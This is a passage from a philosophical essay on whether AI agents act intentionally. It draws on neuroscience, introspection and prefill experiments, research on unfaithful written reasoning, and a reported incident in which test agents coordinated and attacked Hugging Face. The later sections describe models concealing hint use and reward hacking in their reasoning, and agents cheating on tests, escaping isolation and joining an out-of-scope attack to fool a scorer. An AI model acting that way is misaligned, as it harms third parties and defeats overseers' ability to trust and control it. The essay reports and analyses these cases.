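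So an agent can feel that she intended and performed a movement that never happened. But the study doesn't tell us what normally causes movements. Someone can push a parked car's speedometer needle to 60, but this doesn't show that the needle is wrong when the car is moving. The needle doesn't make the car move, and perhaps felt intentions likewise indicate that a movement is under way without causing it. Or perhaps the current produced the feeling of an intention without the state that usually moves the arm.

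### Libet's clock and Schurger's noise

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, participants reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move, which placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement on average. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it, so the conscious decision comes too late to start it. He thought people could still veto the movement.

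The build-up is too faint to see in a single trial, so Libet averaged about 40 recordings, lined up at the moment of movement. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued that this method could create the appearance of a build-up. In their model, a level of activity *x* changes from moment to moment according to

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+(I-k\,x_t)\,\Delta t+c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

where *I* is a steady push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and ξ is random noise scaled by *c*. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. The push alone isn't enough to reach it, so the crossing happens when the noise happens to drift upwards. Averaging backwards from the crossings will therefore show a gradual rise, even though nothing was decided when the rise began. Similarly, anyone who averages a share's price over the days before each record high will find that it was rising,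 even if its movements were random.

Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable times and telling them to move as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses tended to follow a drift that had started before the click. Nobody could have been preparing for the click, so the drift seems to go on all the time, and people respond sooner when it is already close to the threshold.

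If this is right, the decision happens when the activity crosses the threshold, close to when people say they felt the urge. That removes Libet's reason for thinking the urge comes too late to cause the movement, but it doesn't show that the urge does cause it. Reports of when the urge occurred may also be unreliable. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone just after people pressed a button, and the later the tone, the later people said they had decided to press it.

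Libet's participants also had an earlier intention, since they had agreed to flex a wrist at some point. Noise may explain the exact moment a participant moved, but it doesn't explain why she flexed her wrist instead of whistling.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The 2025 Anthropic study that changed Texas to California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. Activations that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, even though the model writes one word at a time and could have waited until the end of the second line to find a rhyme.

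When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the line ended in the added word about 70% of the time. This is much better evidence than an explanation from the model would be, because changing the model's state produced a corresponding change in the line. There was no such correspondence in the case of the climber whose hand went slack.

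As with longitude, a probe may be able to read the coming rhyme from an activation even if the model doesn't use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore also tests whether replacing the activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme changes the ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests models from four families by altering the activation at a single early point, such as the line break, and checking the rhyme several words later.

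*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that such changes could make the larger Qwen-3 models it tested (8 and 14 billion parameters) end on a different rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. But when the researchers gave those new words to an unaltered model, it still finished with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words did little to prepare for the new rhyme. A poet who means to end on "rabbit" will usually lead up to it, perhaps by mentioning an animal or something hungry, and these models seem to do less of that.

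The model may also not have settled on an ending. Before the second line began, Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, and it used "habit" when "rabbit" was no longer active. An intention is supposed to settle which option the agent will take, but these activations might be more like options the model was still considering.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Unlike people in choice-blindness experiments, a language model usually still has its original choice in front of it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which fifteen models choose between two answers and are then told that they preferred the other one. Each model's first reply stays in the conversation, so the model could detect the switch by rereading it. Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether it uses anything besides the text.

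Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. He used a feature called prefilling, which lets someone else write the beginning of a model's reply. One trial went as follows:

1. The model read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and the user asked what word came to mind.
2. The experimenter filled in the reply as "bread".
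3. The user asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model said it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeated the conversation, but added a pattern of activation for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence about the painting. This time the model said that it had meant the word.

Lindsey got the pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. After he added the pattern, the model also made up a reason, claiming it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting (Anthropic, *Signs of introspection in large language models*, 2025).

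Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Adding the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often, but only when he added it within a certain range of layers. The effect peaked slightly over halfway through the network. It was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in many other models.

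Several controls rule out simple explanations. Adding the concept of an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the concept has to match the word. Adding "bread" only while the model processed the later question didn't have the effect either, so the concept has to be present before the word appears. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the original sentence, in case the added pattern had made it misread the sentence as being about bread. The results look somewhat stronger because Lindsey counted the model as accepting the word even if it claimed the word and then backed away from its own explanation, as it did with "bread".

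The experiment is good evidence that the model's claim to have meant a word depends on its earlier activations, but not that an intention caused the word. The experimenter wrote "bread", so it would have been there whatever the activations were. When the model accepts the word as intended, it makes the same mistake as the man who liked earrings, and it even supplies a reason. The rhyme experiment shows that a state inside a model can cause its words. This one shows that a state can also make the model claim it meant a word that the state didn't cause.

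### Can models detect what researchers add?

Lindsey also asked models whether they could detect an added concept. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named one on about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to notice anything in 100 trials with nothing added. It had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own reply. But Lindsey had told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

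*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a concept made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This shift accounted for all of its apparent success at detecting the concept. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift. A tendency to say "yes" also can't explain how the small model located concepts. When Hahami and colleagues added a concept to one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

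In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the added pattern before asking a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether there had been one, so the model could only use what it had stored from earlier in the conversation. The probability that it answered "yes" was 0.2% without an added concept and 0.3% with one. When they also gave it a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability was 0.8% without a concept and 39.9% with one. Adding a concept barely changed the model's answers to questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on some questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore come from how an added concept interacts with uncertainty.

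A model's reports about itself also depend on how people have trained it to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in another open model, Gemma 3 27B, to one group of features. These features respond to the disturbance and suppress a second group that otherwise produces the answer "no". A largely separate mechanism identifies the concept. Removing a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The model's usual denials were therefore poor evidence that it had nothing to detect.

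Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model that detects an added concept may only be detecting that something is odd. They included trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these topics as added thoughts. The models couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart even when they could answer "the prompt was manipulated". Singh and colleagues add that a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large might be very accurate without representing its own states.

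Neither objection easily explains the result with "bread". An unrelated concept should make the model behave just as oddly and be just as inclined to say "yes", but it doesn't make the model as likely to say it intended the word. The model seems to compare the word with something specific in its earlier activations, though it is harder to say whether that is an intention.

### An intention or a likely word?

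Anthropic suggests that the model compares the word it finds in its reply with its stored prediction of the next word, which Anthropic calls an "intention", in quotation marks. Lindsey uses the term because the model's predictions about its own replies determine what it writes. But a prediction isn't always an intention. A person with a cold can predict that she will sneeze without intending to, and a language model also assigns probabilities to what the user will type next.

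Direction of fit gives one way to tell an intention from a prediction, as with Anscombe's two lists. When the model calls "bread" an accident, it treats the mistake as one in its reply, not in its prediction. But its developers train it to resist words that others insert into its replies, so it may just have learned to apologise for improbable words there.

A concept can be active in a model without making the corresponding word more likely. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, activations for "aquariums" were stronger than when he told it not to think about them, but they had faded to normal levels by the final layer, which produces the words. So the pattern he adds in the prefill experiment could be more than a raised probability for "bread". We can't tell from the experiment whether it is, because he took the pattern from a model that was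 about to talk about bread.

In a follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to a plan. When they asked chat models to think of a food and say why it was interesting, the models kept choosing the same few foods, while models trained only to predict text varied much more. If they started a chat model's reply with a different food, the model's uncertainty about each later word increased. They take this to show that the model had committed to a topic before it wrote anything.

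They then had Llama-3.1-70B report whether someone else had begun its answer. When they had started the answer themselves, with haggis or one of four other topics, the model gave the correct report a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They replaced what the model had stored while reading the question with what it would have stored if the question had asked it to describe that topic. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the other. When the model had freely chosen its own topic, the same replacement could instead make it report that someone else had begun the answer.

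This may show less than it seems to. A stored question about haggis contains a request to describe haggis, as well as any intention to do so. The model might only be checking whether the answer fits the question it seems to have received, and an answer about haggis would fit whoever wrote it.

Consistent choices don't require a decision on each occasion either. Suppose a language model answers the same prompt 50 times, and 45 replies are about pizza and 5 are about sushi. The activations before the first word are the same each time, so the replies differ because words are selected at random. Those activations couldn't have settled that a particular reply would be about sushi.

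*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examined this problem with a game in which a model is supposed to have made a secret choice. If nothing in its context recorded a choice, the model had no particular choice to report later. When the researchers put a choice in the context, the model assigned it a probability of about 99.9% when asked. Two models also recovered the underlying value in all 160 cases. So models can keep to a choice once it exists, but a model that talks about its secret choice may not have made one yet.

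### Reasons written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can help cause the answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to test whether it affected the answer. On some tasks these changes often altered the answer, but on others they hardly ever did, so the model would have given the same answer without most of its stated reasons.

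The reasoning can also leave out what changed the answer. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with small nudges towards a wrong answer, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but of 426 explanations that supported a nudged answer, only one mentioned the nudge.

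Models trained to reason at length did better, though not well. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to earned a high score. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

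An explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false reason. Someone explaining why she bought a car may not mention the advertisement that first interested her, yet everything she says may be true. But models sometimes also give false accounts. In the Anthropic study of rhymes, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition.

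In another case, the model had to calculate a cosine that was too hard for it, and the user suggested a final answer. The written steps seemed to lead to that answer, but the activations showed that the model had worked backward from the user's answer to choose an intermediate number that would produce it. In a sense, the written number did lead to the answer, because the model used it in the next step, but the text didn't include the model's reason for writing that number.

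A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, models needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing from someone reading their reasoning. This makes sense, because a model has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and in long calculations they are mostly in the text. Written reasoning is a less reliable guide to motives, which may require no calculation.

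Explanations given after a choice are weaker evidence of what caused it. In the secret-choice game, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* also had a model's choice selected at random and then asked the model about it. The model's explanations fitted whichever choice had been selected. But when the researchers had put both a choice and a reason in the context beforehand, the model gave that reason.

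The same method could test the software agent's claim about disk space. If the agent wrote down this aim before it acted, someone could change the note to say that the aim is to remove outdated files, then rerun the job from that point. If the agent now deletes a small old file instead of a large new one, the note affects what it does. If it deletes the same file and only its explanation changes, the stated aim probably wasn't the reason for the deletion.

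## Whether an artificial agent acts intentionally

Suppose a user tells the software agent to free up disk space, and it deletes an old video. The deletion might be a malfunction, or an intentional action by the agent, the user, or both. For example, if a manager tells her assistant to shred a letter and he does, each of them destroyed it on purpose.

### Whose act was the deletion?

If the user had asked the agent to delete the video, his intention would explain the deletion, and the agent's part might be no bigger than that of a delete key. But he asked only for more space, and may have forgotten that the video existed. His intention explains why the agent deleted some file, but not why it deleted this one, so if an intention explains that, it is the agent's.

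The answer also depends on how the deletion came about. The table assumes that the agent can have intentions, which is still in question.

| What happened | Whose act was deleting the video? |
|---|---|
| The user named the video, and the agent deleted it | The user's and the agent's, on purpose |
| The user asked for space, and the agent chose the video | The agent's, on purpose |
| The agent meant to delete a copy, but the name pointed to the original | The agent's, but not on purpose |
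| The agent wrote a command to list its files, and a faulty tool deleted the video | Nobody's |
| The agent would have written the same command whatever its aim was | Nobody's, as with the climber's hand |

An agent that deletes the video to free up space and one that would delete it whatever its aim write the same command. To tell them apart, we have to change the aim and rerun the job. Watching what the agent does next also helps. An agent that means to free up space will look for another large file if the video is locked, and will leave the video alone if the user has just made enough room himself. On Ward and colleagues' definition, leaving it alone would show that the agent had intended to free up space. But a thermostat can pass that test too, so we also have to look for an intention inside the agent, which requires knowing what counts as the agent.

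### Which thing is the agent?

The aim of freeing up the user's disk can't belong to the trained network, because the network is a set of numbers that may be running thousands of jobs at once and would be the same if he had never asked for anything. The character the model presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name, can have aims, as Sherlock Holmes does, but a character can't delete files. The remaining candidates are the running copy of the network, which has this job in its context, and the larger system made up of the copy, its notes and its tools.

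List favours treating the whole system as the agent. He argues that free will belongs to the agent that a computer implements and not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This choice also makes the action criterion easier to apply, because writing a command is then a change in the agent itself, whereas the command would be outside the agent if the agent were only the network. The whole system makes this change without doing anything else as a means, so writing the command can be a basic action, as moving a finger is for a person, and the agent needn't intend anything about its own activations.

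The more parts we include, the less obvious it is that they form one agent. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. If an agent's notes list Reno at 120° west but its activations represent it as being at 117°, the agent is still fairly unified as long as it always acts on the notes. It would be less of an agent if it sometimes acted on the activations instead.

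It can also be hard to say how many agents there are. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model.

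If the agent is the trained network, nearly all the attackers were one agent, which wrote tens of thousands of messages to itself. But each copy had its own task, budget and name, and the copies' interests could conflict. One copy promised to try an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task but might help the others. It then tried to put this off for two hours, but another copy urged it to keep its promise, and it seems to have gone ahead. This is easier to understand as a disagreement between two agents.

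The whole group may also have been an agent. The copies wrote about a "collective", and List thinks that corporations can be agents in their own right. The group had coordinators and conventions for telling other copies to wait, but some copies ignored these or changed files that others relied on. By Shea's standard, a single copy was a better candidate for agency than the group.

### Why the agents joined the attack

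To pass a test task, an agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. This was impossible for many agents, so they looked for ways to cheat. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for solutions. METR found that they were mostly curious about the automated scorer and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of them already had the right code but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's first report had also said they were looking for solutions, according to *AI Safety* (2026).

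Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that agents wrote before they acted. They used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most new agents arrived.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
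| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several labels, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two. Like Davidson's poisoner, these agents had two motives. The labels record the reasons agents mentioned, so they can't show which ones the agents acted on. The labelling model also classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. But the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and copies of it had joined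 the attack.

The agents' actions are better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they found a way to work out the code for any of their tasks. An agent that wanted only the code could have submitted it and stopped, so getting the code can't have been the whole reason for those that already had it and attacked anyway. One of the main coordinators on the board also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company and the programs used in the test.

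The agents had concluded from a paper about the test that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, and they wanted to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such check, and any agent could have passed by submitting its code. A scorer that doesn't exist can't cause anything, so an explanation of the attack has to mention how the agents represented it. I think this makes the attack a stronger case for the action criterion than the deleted video, since a mistaken belief and a goal explain days of coordinated work that would otherwise make little sense.

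Still, nobody changed the agents' aims to see what they would do, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident, in which agents that can't finish a task ask for help on a channel nobody assigned to them, and found that agents did this only in some conditions. The same approach might show why agents join an attack. Training may also be part of the explanation, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents could still have helped each other on purpose, just as a lifeguard who rescues someone because of her training does so on purpose.

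### Learning to act for a later reward

Training may be what gives a system goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske's theory of action, according to which a bird's pecking is an action if the bird learns to peck at red pellets because one of its visual states indicates them. But AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, meets the same conditions. It learns to answer "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

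Butlin's solution is that an agent produces its outputs because of what they lead to. AlexNet can't do this, because its trainers give it the right label for each picture and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs do affect what it faces next, and it learns from rewards instead of correct answers. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

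$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ gives less weight to later rewards.

Suppose an agent with a full disk has two options. It can save a shortened report, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the job, or it can delete a file, which brings no reward but lets it save the full report for a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9, start every estimate at 0, and let each adjustment cover half of the error. The first time the agent deletes a file and saves the full report, its estimate for deleting stays at 0, but its estimate for saving the full report rises to 5. The second time, the error for deleting is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for deleting rises to 2.25, which is more than the reward for the shortened report. The agent will now delete files because of what deleting leads to, although deleting itself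 has never been rewarded.

Like AlexNet, a language model in the first stage of its training doesn't affect its later inputs, because the next word it sees comes from the training text. But developers now also reward software agents for completing long tasks. They generally use algorithms other than Q-learning, but the agent's outputs still affect its later inputs, and its reward depends on how the whole task turns out. By Butlin's standard, such a system is an agent in a minimal sense.

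That doesn't show that it has an intention on any given occasion. An agent that has learned to delete large files when a disk is full might do so out of habit, even for a user who has said space doesn't matter. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also treat dispositions to act separately from internal representations. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but a system could satisfy those conditions and, like AlexNet, never act for a purpose.

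### List's case for choice

List argues that an AI system can have free will, which he defines by three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control*: those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A competent adult signing a contract meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't. To decide whether an AI system meets them, List would ask whether we have to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour. Political scientists, for example, explain votes by assuming that voters compared several parties, any of which they could have chosen, and picked one. If we can explain an AI system's behaviour well only in this way, that is evidence that it really makes choices. Unlike Dennett, List treats the need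 for such an explanation only as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

The second condition seems hard for a computer to meet, because the exact state of the machine, including the numbers it uses to pick words at random, allows only one next command. List replies that choice belongs to a coarser level of description. Suppose that over 100 runs, with the same aim and knowing about the same files, the agent deletes the video 80 times and an old backup 20 times. Given only its aim and what it knows, it could have done either. This seems right, but by the same reasoning a tossed coin can land heads or tails, so the other two conditions have to explain why the agent chooses and the coin doesn't.

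The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence that an agent of this kind could stay out of the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, but Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused after judging another agent's conduct to be malicious. That agent may have read different messages from the others, though, in which case it faced a different situation.

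I'm less convinced that needing an intentional explanation is good evidence of choice, because which explanations we need depends partly on our own limits. List denies that a chess computer chooses, since we can describe it as a rule that maps each position to the next. But for a strong program, nobody could write out that rule without mentioning which moves the program rates as best, and List admits in a footnote that this might mean the program does choose. Also, even if we need beliefs and goals to explain most of what the software agent does, deleting the video could be an exception.

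### Keshet's case against it

Keshet argues for the opposite conclusion in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that bears commitments.
2. Such agency requires original aboutness and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack original aboutness and can't take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
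5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still think the agent deleted the video on purpose. Keshet uses "bearing commitments" to mean being able to treat an action as one's own and to answer for it or repudiate it. A two-year-old who throws her cup on the floor may not be able to do that, but she still throws it on purpose. The copy that promised to run an experiment, wavered and then went ahead had a commitment in the weaker sense of sticking to a plan. Keshet would say this only looks like commitment, because the copy has no standpoint from which to make one.

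So the fourth step matters most. Part of it is the claim that a model's aboutness is derived, and whether that is true depends on which theory of aboutness is right. The claim is most plausible for a model's words, which may get their meaning from human writing as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view even for sentences nobody has written before, but think it faces a challenge when a model produces a new act of reference. The agents on the message board seem to have done this when they gave themselves names that no person had ever used for them, and others wrote to them by those names. One could reply that people invented naming and the agents only copied the practice.

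Keshet also argues that a model has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what it writes. The prefill experiment counts against the strongest version of this claim, because whether a model disowned an inserted word depended on its own earlier activations. However, the experimenter could also get the model to accept a word it hadn't chosen. Keshet's example is a model that tells one person that promises must be kept and later justifies breaking them to another. If the agent is a running copy of the model, these may be two agents who disagree. A copy that contradicted itself within one job, and couldn't correct the contradiction when someone pointed it out, would be better evidence for Keshet's claim.

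His remaining point is that sampling is not choosing, because picking words at random doesn't make anyone the author of the result. That is true, but it doesn't rule out authorship either, and developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word. Suppose 99% of the probability goes to commands that free up space, split evenly between deleting the video and deleting the backup. Chance then explains why the agent deleted the video rather than the backup, but not why it freed up space. Once the agent has written "delete the video" in its plan, its later steps depend on that text. Similarly, a woman who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants still walks to the winning one on purpose.

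Keshet says that training doesn't involve sampling, because the model is given the correct preceding words instead of its own. This is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own outputs and is rewarded for their results. His argument therefore doesn't cover the stage that gives the best reason to call these systems agents.

He considers the functionalist reply that a state is a belief or an intention if it has the right causal role, and answers that matching someone's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Block's lookup table supports that answer, but functionalists also require internal states that affect one another in the right ways, and the table has none. He also responds to those who think free will requires only responding to reasons, saying that models follow statistical correlations instead.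 List could reply that following correlations and responding to reasons are two descriptions of one system, just as "her neurons fired" doesn't conflict with "she had a reason".

One agent in the incident had set up a risky experiment on the scorer. It wrote that the danger of failing its own task outweighed the likely benefit, and removed the experiment minutes before it submitted. If different estimates would have led it to act differently, it was responding to reasons in a sense that satisfies the action criterion. Keshet also requires a system to recognise reasons *as* reasons, and it is hard to see how any transcript could show that.

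### Borrowed goals

Even if the agent acts on goals, those goals may not be its own. People chose what to reward and wrote its instructions, so one might say that it gets its goals from them and cares about nothing itself. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but whose objectives and limits come from human design and use.

People don't choose their first goals either. We evolved to feel hunger, and we got many of our other goals from our upbringing. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's character, nobody would have it. People sometimes examine and reject the goals they grew up with, while a user can replace an agent's goal by typing a sentence. This difference concerns how firmly the agent holds its goals, not whether it acts on them intentionally. A soldier acts intentionally when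 he carries out his orders, even though a sentence can change them too.

Agents may also find means that nobody gave them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test but told them to use only the intended weakness. If they attacked Hugging Face as a means of passing, they intended the attack, even though the goal of passing came from OpenAI.

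The objection that the agent cares about nothing is harder to answer. Some of the agents on the board gave up their own chance of success to help the others, so they cared in the sense of putting one thing ahead of another. But this doesn't show that they felt anything, or that success would have been good for them. A clerk can stamp a form on purpose without caring whether it gets stamped. She does care about something else, such as her wages, and one could argue that every intention must depend on something the agent cares about in this fuller sense. But then we couldn't say that spiders spin webs on purpose until we found out whether they feel anything.

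The state criterion also supports the objection. On the stronger reading of "matters to the entity", an agent for which nothing can go well or badly has no states about the world. It then has no intentions, because an intention is a state about a change. Anyone who thinks the agent deleted the video on purpose has to reject the stronger reading or explain how something could go well or badly for the agent.

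### Responsibility and moral status

Even if the agent deleted the video on purpose, it may not be to blame. List holds that responsibility also requires the capacity to think in moral terms, which other animals largely lack, even those that make choices, such as the great apes. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents in the Hugging Face incident realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. That looks like moral thinking, but Keshet denies that producing moral language is enough, and he leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. They can be responsible even if he is wrong about the models. A manager who orders her assistant to shred evidence is still responsible if he shreds it on purpose, and a company can be negligent about attacks it didn't direct.

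Courts may not need to settle what the agent intended. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and has never been a simple report on someone's mental state. They say the law often infers intent, imputes it or even treats a fiction as fact. A court could therefore treat the deletion as intended, so that the user could recover his losses from someone, without deciding whether the agent has states about anything.

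Whether an entity has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, is a separate question from whether it acts intentionally. A newborn baby has moral status, though she does little or nothing on purpose. A corporation may act on purpose, if List is right, but it has no feelings, and few people think that dissolving one wrongs the corporation itself. Freire and colleagues likewise note that attributing agency to a system doesn't commit anyone to the view that it has experiences or welfare. The two questions are linked only if intending something requires consciousness, as it would if all original content came from experience. In that case, nobody could show that the agent meant to delete the video without first showing that it has experiences.
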